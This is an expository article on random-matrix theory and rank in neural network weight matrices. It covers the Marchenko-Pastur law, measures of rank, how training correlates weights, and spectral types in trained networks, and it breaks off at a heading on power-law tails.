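# Correlated weights and rank collapse in trained neural network layers

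## What are independent weights, and how is a layer's rank measured?

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of numbers, its weight matrix, and passes the result to the next layer. Before training, a program fills the table with random numbers, drawing each one without regard to the others, so the weights start out independent. Training then adjusts all of them on the same data, and they come to depend on one another. Random-matrix theory, the branch of probability that deals with large tables of random numbers, predicts in detail what a layer looks like while its weights are independent, so departures from the prediction are evidence of what training did. These departures are also relevant to how many separate directions a layer uses, which is roughly its rank. In some networks the rank of a layer falls to almost nothing, which researchers call rank collapse.

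Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, write a layer as Wx + b followed by a nonlinearity. Here x is the input, W the weight matrix and b a list of constants. The nonlinearity acts on each number separately; a common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least M. Each row then holds the incoming weights of one neuron, one weight per input. (For a layer with more inputs than neurons one transposes W, which leaves its singular values alone.)

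Each entry usually starts with a variance equal to a constant divided by N, which keeps the singular values of order one however large the layer is. The examples below use variance 1 to simplify the arithmetic. Multiplying every weight by the same constant rescales the singular values but doesn't change any of the measures of rank.

The singular value decomposition splits W into one-dimensional maps:

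W = ν₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ν₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + ν_M u_M v_Mᵀ

The vectors v are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the vectors u are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. W multiplies the input's component along v₁ by the singular value ν₁ and places the result along u₁. It does the same for every other pair, and the output is the sum of the results. The layer strongly amplifies input directions with large singular values, while directions with a singular value of zero have no effect on the output. Most formulas use the matrix X = WᵀW/N instead of W. The eigenvectors of X are the vectors v, and its eigenvalues are λ = ν²/N.

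### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The entries of a weight matrix are independent when each is drawn separately from one distribution. If a 400 by 100 matrix has independent entries, knowing 39,999 of them doesn't help predict the last one.

It would be natural to expect the eigenvalues of X for this matrix to sit close to 1, since every input direction has the same expected strength. They do not, and El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, calls the result surprising. The eigenvalues spread out over a fixed interval, and the spread persists however large the matrix grows, provided that the ratio Q = N/M stays the same. For entries with mean zero and variance σ², the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the limiting density of eigenvalues as

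ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ), between the edges λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

and zero elsewhere. With Q = 4 and σ² = 1 the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. For a square matrix they are 0 and 4. The upper edge is sharp even in matrices of moderate size. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the scatter of the largest eigenvalue about it as shrinking like M^(−2/3), and for 100 columns it comes to a few hundredths.

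The entries need not be Gaussian for the Marchenko-Pastur law to hold. Yaskov (2015), in *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, proves that for independent entries with mean zero and variance 1, the law holds exactly when the Lindeberg condition does, meaning that entries larger than any fixed multiple of √M account for a vanishing share of the total variance. Keeping the largest eigenvalue at the edge requires a stronger condition. A finite fourth moment is enough, according to *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices* (2015), and heavier tails can push the top eigenvalues past the edge.

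Weights can have heavy tails and still be independent. *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices* (Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet, 2008) studies matrices whose independent entries exceed a large value u with probability falling like u^(−α), with α below 2, so their variance is infinite. After suitable rescaling, the eigenvalue density falls off like λ^(−1−α/2) and has no upper edge.

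When α is between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite. Martin and Mahoney list the limiting spectrum in this range as a power law with no bulk edge, but Yaskov's theorem gives the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law, with at most a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues beyond the edge. In a matrix with a few hundred columns, that fraction may still be large enough to look like a tail, so the two descriptions differ less in practice than in the limit.

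### Three ways to lose independence

*Unequal variances* are the mildest failure, because the entries can still be independent even though they no longer share a single distribution. *Correlation* means that two entries tend to be high together, or that one tends to be high when the other is low. We cannot always distinguish the two from the spectrum alone. Suppose the rows of W are independent draws with the same weight covariance, which is the M by M table of variances and covariances of a neuron's incoming weights. For this case, Bryson, Vershynin and Zhao (2019), in *Marchenko-Pastur law with relaxed independence conditions*, restate a theorem of Bai and Zhou that, under mild conditions, the limiting spectrum depends on the weight covariance only through its eigenvalues.

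Suppose two layers each have 100 inputs and Gaussian weights. In the first layer, the weights are uncorrelated, but they have variance 1.5 for 50 of the inputs and 0.5 for the other 50. In the second, every weight has variance 1, but the inputs form 50 pairs, and the weights within each pair have correlation 0.5. Both weight covariances have 50 eigenvalues equal to 1.5 and 50 equal to 0.5, so the two layers have the same spectrum. But their singular vectors differ. Those with the largest singular values tend to align with the high-variance inputs in the first layer and with sums of paired inputs in the second.

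Some failures of independence can't be detected even by comparing the eigenvalues with the plain Marchenko-Pastur law. *Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Gaussian Observations with Uniform Correlation Decay* (2022) studies Gaussian matrices with correlations across all the entries, and finds that their eigenvalues can still follow this law. If the correlations shrink fast enough as the matrix grows, the largest eigenvalue also stays at the law's upper edge.

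*Dependence without correlation* is the least familiar failure. Suppose a coin toss for each neuron in the 400 by 100 Gaussian matrix decides whether all of its incoming weights are multiplied by √2 or set to zero. Every entry still has mean zero and variance 1, and no two entries are correlated, yet if one weight is zero, the other 99 in its row must be too. About 200 rows remain nonzero, so the spectrum is that of a 200 by 100 matrix, running from 0.09 to 2.91 instead of from 0.25 to 2.25. This is the simplest case of a counterexample that Bryson and colleagues construct.

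In a second example, due to Yaskov, the coin decides which half of the row to replace with zeros, and the remaining half is multiplied by √2. The entries are again uncorrelated but dependent. This time each half of the columns behaves like a 200 by 50 matrix, Q is still 4, and the original Marchenko-Pastur law holds. The two constructions differ in their row lengths. Zeroing whole rows gives squared lengths near 0 or 200, while zeroing half of each row leaves them all near 100, and the law requires nearly equal lengths when the weights are uncorrelated with variance 1. Bryson and colleagues prove that the law also holds for rows built from independent blocks, whatever the dependence inside a block, as long as the largest block is a vanishing fraction of the row and the fourth moments are bounded.

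Based on the same mathematics, El Karoui recommends plotting the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them before using the Marchenko-Pastur equation. For a layer, these vectors are the incoming weights of its neurons. If some neurons have much longer weight vectors than others, a misfit may come from that difference in length rather than from correlation.

### Hard, stable and effective rank

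The *hard rank* of W is the number of singular values above numerical zero. This is the usual rank from linear algebra, and it is fragile because tiny singular values count as much as large ones. A matrix with ten large singular values and ninety tiny but nonzero ones has hard rank 100, the same as a random matrix of the same size. Two softer measures weight the singular values by size.

The *stable rank* is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square:

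stable rank = (ν₁² + … + ν_M²) / ν₁²

It barely moves when the matrix changes slightly, as *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) points out in contrasting it with the hard rank. The *effective rank* comes from entropy. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, …, p_M, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses this form. It ranges from 1, when all the strength is in one direction, to M, when all directions are equally strong.

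The stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, a fact *ER-LoRA* (2025) uses to compare the two, and it can be much lower. For example, if one of 100 singular values is 30 and the rest are 1, the stable rank is 1.1 and the effective rank is about 58. The stable rank measures how dominant the top direction is, while the effective rank comes closer to counting the active directions. Andriianov and colleagues chose the effective rank for compression for this reason. In their language models, cutting each matrix down to its effective rank preserved quality, and cutting further damaged it sharply.

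Some papers compute the entropy from squared singular values, which gives a lower effective rank. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### A 400 by 100 layer

For the random 400 by 100 matrix with unit variance, the eigenvalues of X lie between 0.25 and 2.25 and add up to about 100. The hard rank is 100. The stable rank is 100/2.25, or about 44. The effective rank is about 97 when computed from the singular values and about 88 when computed from their squares.

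A random matrix of this shape has a stable rank of 44, so a trained layer of the same shape with that value shows no loss of stable rank. In general, the random baseline is M/(1 + 1/√Q)², which is M/4 for a square matrix. Entropy needs a random baseline too. Martin and Mahoney divide the entropy of the squared singular values by the logarithm of the hard rank, and give 1 as the value for a random matrix. They measured roughly 0.92 in a 512 by 512 layer at the start of training. The Marchenko-Pastur law also gives 0.92 for a square random matrix of that size, so the shortfall from 1 did not come from training.

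Next, add a single learned direction: a rank-one matrix that responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. Let its squared strength be θ² in units of X, meaning that its squared singular value is θ² times N. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, work out what happens to the top of the spectrum in the limit of large matrices. If θ² exceeds 1/√Q, the largest eigenvalue of X leaves the bulk and settles at

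(1 + θ²)(1/Q + θ²) / θ²

Otherwise it stays at the upper edge. For Q = 4, the threshold is 0.5. The formulas also give the squared overlap between the top singular vectors of the combined matrix and the directions v and u, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none.

| Squared strength θ² | Largest eigenvalue of X | Stable rank | Overlap with v | Overlap with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 44.4 | – | – |
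| 0.4 | 2.25 | 44.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 40.4 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 19.6 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

At θ² = 4, the added direction raises the largest eigenvalue to (1 + 4)(0.25 + 4)/4, about 5.3, and the stable rank falls from 44 to about 20. The hard rank is still 100, and the effective rank falls only from about 97 to about 96. A layer's stable rank can therefore fall because one direction has grown, even when the layer has lost none.

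The added component shifts a typical entry by only 0.2, against a random spread of 1, and raises the total squared weight by 4 per cent. It also makes the weights correlated. If v has entries of equal size for all 100 inputs and u varies from neuron to neuron as if at random, any two incoming weights of a neuron have a correlation of about 0.04 in size. That is too small to notice in a scatter plot of two columns, but the component shows in the spectrum because thousands of pairs of weights share one pattern.

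A component below the threshold, such as one with θ² = 0.4, moves neither the largest eigenvalue nor the top singular vectors, and the Marchenko-Pastur fit stays as good as before. But for an input along v, the random part of W produces an output of squared length 400 and the added component contributes another 160, more than a quarter of the total. A layer could hold several such components and still fit well, so a good fit does not show that the layer learned nothing. Berlyand and colleagues, who use the fit to decide how heavily to prune each layer, do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise.

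Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula assumes that the added component has no special relation to the random part. This assumption is less secure for trained layers, because gradient descent computes its updates from the current weights, which depend on their starting values. For these layers, the threshold of 0.5 is better treated as a guide to how large a component can be and still go undetected than as an exact boundary.

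### Rank collapse in weights and in outputs

"Rank collapse" has two meanings. One is *weight rank collapse*, in which W itself loses most of its rank. Martin and Mahoney describe it as a state where one or a few very large eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix loses nearly all of its hard rank. The matrix with one singular value of 30 and 99 equal to 1 has a dominant direction and a stable rank near one, but it has not collapsed by this definition because it keeps its full hard rank.

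*Output rank collapse* concerns what comes out when the network runs on data: the outputs for different inputs, or for the different tokens (pieces of text) in one input, come to lie in very few directions. It depends on the data as well as on the weights. If C is the activation covariance, the covariance of the inputs that the layer receives, then the covariance of Wx + b is

W C Wᵀ

and its rank can exceed neither the rank of W nor that of C. Feed the random 400 by 100 layer with inputs that are all multiples of one vector, and before the nonlinearity its outputs vary along a single line, although W has hard rank 100. The implication in the other direction is stronger: a W of rank 3 confines that variation to three dimensions, whatever the data. The nonlinearity can then bend the outputs into further dimensions, so even this bound stops at Wx + b.

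The rank of a layer's weights and the rank of its outputs differ in practice. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, cite evidence that in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the features often have low rank while the weight matrices do not. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) cites work in which the effective rank of a network's internal representations falls with depth, but this finding does not establish the rank of the weights.

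Weight and feature effective ranks from the same network may not be directly comparable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) computes the effective rank of each of four weight matrices in a transformer block from its singular values, then adds the results. It computes feature effective rank from the covariance of the block's outputs over the training set, after subtracting the mean. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are squared singular values, up to a constant, and using squared values gives a lower effective rank (88 instead of 97 for the random 400 by 100 matrix). A feature rank somewhat below a weight rank is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the outputs have collapsed.

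## How does training on correlated data make weights correlated?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, the measure of error on the training data. The formula for that step ties the weights to the inputs. Write z = Wx + b for the numbers that a layer passes to its nonlinearity, and let the error signal δ be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to z. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input xⱼ on its way to neuron i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢxⱼ. Over a batch of P examples, the full table of derivatives is the average

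∂L/∂W = (1/P) (δ⁽¹⁾x⁽¹⁾ᵀ + δ⁽²⁾x⁽²⁾ᵀ + … + δ⁽ᴾ⁾x⁽ᴾ⁾ᵀ)

Each term is an outer product, a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same input. The weight update from one step therefore has rank at most P. It changes each neuron's incoming weights by a sum of the inputs, weighted by that neuron's error signals. The formula holds in every layer, but beyond the first layer the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers and change during training.

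Suppose two inputs to a neuron have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2. The neuron's two weights change by the averages of δx₁ and δx₂, where δ is the error signal. The difference between these changes is therefore at most √0.2, or 0.45, times the root-mean-square of δ, while their sum can reach 1.95 times it. So weights on positively correlated inputs tend to move together, although they move slowly in opposite directions if the error signal depends only on x₁ − x₂.

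### A linear layer with two correlated inputs

For a single layer without a nonlinearity, the whole course of training has an exact solution. Let the targets be W*x for some fixed matrix W*, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The average outer product is then (W − W*)Σ, where Σ is the activation covariance. With very small steps, and with t standing for the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights follow

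W(t) = W*(I − e^(−Σt)) + W(0)e^(−Σt)

The layer's weights move from their starting values toward the target along each eigenvector of Σ at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For the two inputs above, the eigenvalues are 1.9 along the sum and 0.1 along the difference, so the weights approach the target 19 times faster along the sum.

Give W* independent entries with variance 1, and start from independent weights with variance 0.01. At t = 1 the layer has learned 85 per cent of the target along the sum and less than 10 per cent along the difference. The eigenvalues of the weight covariance are the variances in these two directions, about 0.723 and 0.017, so the correlation between the two incoming weights, taken across neurons, is

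(0.723 − 0.017) / (0.723 + 0.017) ≈ 0.95

The trained weights are correlated even though neither the starting weights nor the target was. Their correlation exceeds the inputs' 0.9 because, early in training, the learned part of the weights is close to tW*Σ, whose covariance is proportional to Σ². Squaring Σ raises the ratio between its eigenvalues from 19 to 361.

The correlation doesn't last. Once the layer has also learned the difference, W(t) is close to W*, whose entries are independent.

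| Training time t | Weight correlation, starting variance 0.01 | Weight correlation, starting variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With larger starting weights, the correlation is negative at first. At t = 0.3, the component along the sum is 57 per cent of its starting value plus 43 per cent of its target value. These two values are independent, so the variance of the component is 0.51. The component along the difference has barely moved, and its variance is still 0.94. The same data and target can produce weight correlations of either sign, depending on the scale of the starting weights.

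The correlation between the weights also depends on the target. If every row of W* were a multiple of (1, −1), so that each neuron had to compute a multiple of the difference between its two inputs, the two weights would end with a correlation of −1 even though the inputs have a correlation of 0.9.

Weight decay can make the correlation permanent. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss (λ is the strength of the penalty here, not an eigenvalue), and training then ends at

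W*Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹

With λ = 1, this solution keeps 66 per cent of the target along the sum and 9 per cent along the difference, which gives a correlation of about 0.96 however long training lasts. With λ = 0.1 the final correlation is 0.57, and with λ = 0.01 it is 0.09. The penalty noticeably affects the weights only where the variance of the data is not much larger than λ.

Training on too few examples has a similar effect. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) point out in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* that gradient flow never changes the weights in directions orthogonal to every training input. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 training examples therefore keeps its starting weights in at least 50 directions. If those starting weights were small, the weight covariance stays far from the identity however long training continues.

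Most practical training runs probably stop well before the correlation would vanish. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) cites measurements by Levi and Oz on several image datasets. The eigenvalues of the pixel covariance, after the first few, fall roughly like i^(−1−α), where i is the eigenvalue's position in descending order and α is at most 1/2. With α = 1/2, a linear layer under plain gradient descent would take 1,000 times as long to learn the 1,000th direction as the 10th.

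In this example the rows of W(t) are still independent, and training has changed only their shared covariance. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, describe trained nonlinear networks the same way. In wide image classifiers with fixed spatial filters, new weights drawn from the measured covariances gave accuracy similar to that of the trained weights. The researchers caution that a purely Gaussian version of this description seems too restrictive for trained networks in general.

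### Noise in the targets

If the targets contain random errors, a layer trained to convergence also fits those errors, most strongly in the directions where the inputs vary least. The resulting error in the weights has covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. For the two inputs above, which have a correlation of 0.9, the errors in their weights have a correlation of −0.9.

Coeurdoux and colleagues work out the consequences for the spectrum of a linear layer that is a large square matrix. They track the eigenvalues of the layer plus its transpose, which are easier to calculate than the layer's singular values. The target matrix has a single direction v with strength θ. Half of the directions in the data are fast, with a singular value of 1, and the other half are slow, with a singular value of 0.1. With θ = 6, an outlier leaves the bulk as the layer learns the target through the fast directions. Later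 the slow directions fit the noise, amplified tenfold, until the bulk is wide enough to absorb the outlier, and v can no longer be recovered from any eigenvector.

A stronger target direction keeps its outlier, and a weak one never produces an outlier. If all directions have the same variance, any outlier that appears stays. The calculations support but do not prove the conjecture that every case follows one of these patterns. Simulations with a power-law covariance gave the same patterns, with a temporary outlier for θ = 2 and 3 and a lasting one for θ = 10.

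In a two-layer network with a tanh nonlinearity, the outlier appeared in both layers at the same time and later disappeared from both. In a small model of attention, the layer that transformers use to combine tokens, only the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, showed this rise and fall. The outliers in the key matrix were perpendicular to the target direction, so an outlier alone does not show that a layer has learned the target.

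### Deep linear networks

Adding a second linear layer changes the course of learning, even though the network can still compute only linear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case y = W₂W₁x for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Here the weights have no input correlations to inherit. What is left is the correlation between inputs and outputs, the average of yxᵀ, whose singular value decomposition is

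s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or mode, links a pattern v in the inputs to a pattern u in the outputs with strength s. Let a and b be the strengths of one mode in the first and second layers. If the modes do not interact at the start, the outer-product rule reduces to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one over the learning rate. Each layer's growth is proportional to the strength of the other, so a mode grows slowly while both are small. When a = b, their product p = ab obeys τ dp/dt = 2p(s − p). It rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches half of its final value s after a time of about (τ/2s) log(s/p₀), where p₀ is its starting value.

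Two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at one millionth, are half learned at 1.9τ and 6.9τ respectively. At 4τ the first is complete, while the second has reached 0.3 per cent of its final value. Their singular values in W₁ are then 2 and about 0.05, so one pattern dominates the first layer, and the layer's incoming weights are correlated although its inputs are not. A single linear layer would have learned both modes at the same relative rate, so the stronger mode is learned first here because of the network's depth.

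Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It also fit a tanh network reasonably well on the same task, which used 32 perpendicular input patterns and outputs with a tree-like structure. They expect the fit for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

Structure without input correlations has a biological parallel, though in activations rather than weights. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), recordings from the visual cortex of mice show a power-law covariance spectrum even when experimenters have removed the spatial correlations from the images.

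With correlated inputs, the modes stay separate only if the input covariance and the input-output correlation share the same input directions. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) gives exact trajectories for that case, which depend on the variance of each input direction and how strongly it correlates with the output. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) study a two-layer network where these two sets of directions differ. Their inputs have extra variance along one direction μ, and the target is βᵀx for a unit vector β.

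When the starting weights are small, the first layer initially grows along Σβ, the correlation between inputs and output. In their main simulation, the variance is 21 along μ, the data's main direction, and 1 in every other direction. The cosine between β and μ is only 0.3, but the cosine between Σβ and μ is 0.99, and that between Σβ and β is 0.44. The first layer therefore points almost exactly along μ when the loss first drops sharply. Afterwards the weights turn towards β, and the loss falls more gradually. If training stopped after the sharp drop, the layer would reflect the covariance of the data much more than the target, much as in the two-input example at t = 1.

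### One large step in a nonlinear network

Nonlinear networks can rarely be solved this completely, but their first step of training can be analysed. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network with random starting weights, keeping the second layer fixed. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and Gaussian, that the nonlinearity is smooth and centred on zero, and that the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples all grow in proportion.

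At the start, the output of the network is close to zero, so the error on each example is close to minus its target y. The error signal of neuron i is this error times the neuron's output weight aᵢ and the slope of the nonlinearity. Replacing the slope by its average μ₁ changes little, because the deviations mostly cancel over many examples. Neuron i therefore moves by roughly aᵢμ₁ times

β̂ = (1/n) (y⁽¹⁾x⁽¹⁾ + … + y⁽ⁿ⁾x⁽ⁿ⁾)

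In the first step, every neuron's weights move along the same vector β̂, the measured correlation between inputs and target, so the update has approximately rank one. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula applies to this step because neither β̂ nor the output weights depend on the initial weights W(0).

For a 400 by 100 layer with a tanh nonlinearity, 400 examples and a noiseless linear target of variance 1, the squared strength of the update is θ² = 0.115η², where η is the learning rate in Ba and colleagues' scaling. It reaches the threshold of 0.5 near η = 2.1. A step with η = 2 does not visibly change the spectrum. With η = 4, the largest eigenvalue of X is 3.2, well above the bulk's upper edge of 2.25, and the corresponding singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.65 with the true target direction. The overlap is below 1 partly because β̂ is estimated from only 400 examples. The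 bulk still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.

This theory assumes uncorrelated inputs, so the outlier reflects how the inputs relate to the target, not to one another. With correlated Gaussian inputs and a linear target, the average of yx is Σβ instead of β, and the outlier would align more with the leading directions of the data, as in the first phase that Watanabe and colleagues describe. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies one-step learning with such inputs, varying the extra variance and its alignment with the target to find when the step improves predictions.

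The step size also affects what the network can compute. Ba and colleagues prove that when η stays fixed as the network grows, the new features improve on random ones but still cannot beat the best linear model. With steps that grow like √N, they can beat it for some targets. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) explains that this is possible because, after a large step, the features respond nonlinearly to the input's component along the outlier.

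Such a step can alter the bulk too. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) finds that the bulk's weight covariance becomes uneven when the number of examples is only proportional to the number of inputs. With considerably more examples, a uniform bulk is a good approximation. One therefore cannot always treat the rest of the matrix as independent noise after removing the outlier.

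### More steps and more directions

A first step can find only the linear part of the target. If the target is the cubic x³ − 3x of one input direction, its average product with x is zero, and β̂ contains nothing but sampling noise. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, therefore analyse a second step. They let the two step sizes grow like N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, and show that the second step can add up to

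α₂ / (1/2 − α₁), rounded down,

further directions. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, it adds none. On the same batch, two such steps are then equivalent to one step of their combined size.

Reusing the same examples for a second gradient step can align a new direction in the weights with the target. Moniri and Hassani tested the cubic target with 14,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples, setting α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. After two steps on the same examples, the weight matrix had two outliers, and the singular vector of the second aligned with the target direction. This alignment was absent when the second step used fresh examples. The second gradient multiplies each target value by powers of the first step's prediction. On a repeated example, that prediction contains some of the example's target value, so the product can reveal a relation that doesn't appear in the plain average.

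*Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024) tracks the outlier over several training steps of fixed relative size and into the layer's outputs, where the corresponding eigenvector aligns with the labels of test examples. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a related sequence in deeper networks trained layer by layer. Each neuron's weights first move towards the correlation between the labels and the features it receives. A smaller term then amplifies those weights according to a covariance in which each example counts in proportion to its label.

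The second term comes from the same sum of outer products. For small weights, the slope of the nonlinearity contains a part proportional to wᵀx, so each example contributes a multiple of x(xᵀw) to the update. Summing over examples multiplies w by a label-weighted version of the covariance. Repeating the step is a form of power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) uses this to show how gradient descent finds several relevant directions. The directions that grow are those whose variance depends on the label, which need not be the directions with the most variance overall.

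### Means and covariances first

These calculations suggest that training uses simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, derive such an order for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first align with the difference m between the class means. They then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, C_w⁻¹m, where C_w is the covariance within the classes. The weights respond to fourth-order statistics only later.

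They tested the idea in deeper networks by experiment. They replaced CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three synthetic copies of increasing realism. The first was Gaussian noise with the correct mean and covariance for each class. The other two came from generative models and reproduced more of the higher-order structure. They trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet18, on each copy and measured its accuracy on the real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian copy was as accurate as one trained on the photographs. With the more realistic copies, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

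The order was similar in several other architectures, including a vision transformer. It also appeared in a network first trained on another image dataset, ImageNet, so it does not depend on independent starting weights. The evidence comes mainly from one dataset, and Refinetti and colleagues present the general claim as a conjecture. They measured accuracy, not weights, and networks with different weight matrices can be equally accurate.

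Batterman and Woodward cite this result to support their view that weights take on the correlations present in a dataset. The single-neuron calculation supports a weaker claim, because a neuron's weights can depend on the covariance of its inputs without reproducing it. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and their class means differ by 1 and 0.5. The neuron's weights begin in the ratio 1 to 0.5. They end at Fisher's discriminant, which multiplies these differences by the inverse covariance and gives a ratio of 0.55 to −0.40. The second input now serves mainly to subtract the variation it shares with the first.

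## What do the singular values of trained networks look like?

In the simple networks of the previous section, training often leaves a random bulk with a few outliers. The claim that large trained networks look different comes mainly from a study that Martin and Mahoney posted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. They computed the eigenvalues of X for layers of many trained image and language networks and compared them with the Marchenko-Pastur law. The law described most of the spectrum in small or old networks, but in nearly all of the larger ones they could not find a good fit.

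Their simplest example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. Before training, the eigenvalues of one 512 by 512 layer ran from 0 to about 3.2. After training, most of them still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several lay well above it, the largest at about 7.2. The largest eigenvalue more than doubled while the sum of the squared weights hardly changed, so the stable rank fell by roughly half. The layer had not lost any directions, and its entropy fell only from about 0.92 to just below 0.91.

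### Five types of spectrum

Martin and Mahoney write a trained layer's weight matrix as W ≈ W_rand + Δ, where W_rand is independent Gaussian noise and Δ is what training added. They sort spectra into five main types by how much of the matrix the noise still describes. A sixth type, rank collapse, is a degenerate case. The last column of the table gives the batch sizes at which each type appeared in an experiment described below.

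| Type | Bulk | Above the bulk's edge | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko-Pastur law | Nothing | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | Fits | A shelf of eigenvalues just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | Fits | A few eigenvalues well above the edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | Fits poorly | Many eigenvalues, thinning out gradually | Between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | No acceptable fit | No identifiable edge | 2 |

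LeNet5, a network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, falls between the second and third types. Martin and Mahoney retrained it and examined a 2450 by 500 layer. The bulk ends near 3.5, a few eigenvalues lie between 3.5 and 5, and clear outliers reach about 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, the eigenvalues of a 9216 by 4096 layer reach about 30, not much higher than in LeNet5, but the bulk has no visible edge. Its density flattens out into a long tail, whereas a Marchenko-Pastur density drops ever more steeply toward its upper edge.

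Martin and Mahoney measure this difference with the MP soft rank, which is the upper edge of the fitted bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue. Unlike ordinary rank, it does not count directions. It is 1 for a random matrix, about 0.44 for the 512 by 512 layer above and about 0.14 for LeNet5. They set it to 0 when no bulk fits.

They call their scheme a visual taxonomy, and some spectra don't fit it well. For AlexNet they chose the best Marchenko-Pastur curve by eye. One layer of InceptionV3, a later image classifier, has a spectrum with two humps, and they could not tell whether its tail was heavy or only looked heavy because of the second hump.

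### The batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney produced all five types in one architecture by training a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and changing only the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each gradient step, from 500 down to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer, a 4096 by 384 matrix, passed through the five types in order, and the spectrum of the next layer showed four of them. The stable rank of both layers also fell, while test accuracy generally rose, though apparently not at the smallest batch sizes.

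At a batch size of 16, fitting the bulk of the singular values required setting aside nine outliers in each layer. The network sorts images into ten classes, and the softmax at its output makes the ten error signals for each example sum to zero, so at most nine can vary independently. This may explain why there are nine outliers, although the nonlinearities between the layers can spread the updates over more directions.

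Martin and Mahoney propose that training with small batches can pick up fine correlations in the data that disappear when a step averages over many examples. In 2018 they wrote that this explained the generalization gap, the tendency of networks trained with large batches to do worse on new data. In the 2021 version they say only that their results suggest an explanation. They also cite a larger study by Shallue and colleagues, which found that large batches do not in themselves harm performance on new data if enough computation is available.

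A simpler possibility is that the small-batch networks received more training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them takes 100 steps at a batch size of 500 and 25,000 steps at a batch size of 2. In the linear layer of the previous section, the weights depended on the number of steps times the learning rate. The learning rate was the same in every run here, so that product would differ by a factor of 250 per pass. Martin and Mahoney repeated the runs with ten times as much training and saw substantially the same spectra. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because ten is much less than 250. They also state that varying the learning rate would have had the same effect as varying the batch size, as one would expect if the distance the weights travel matters most.

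### Are the tails power laws?

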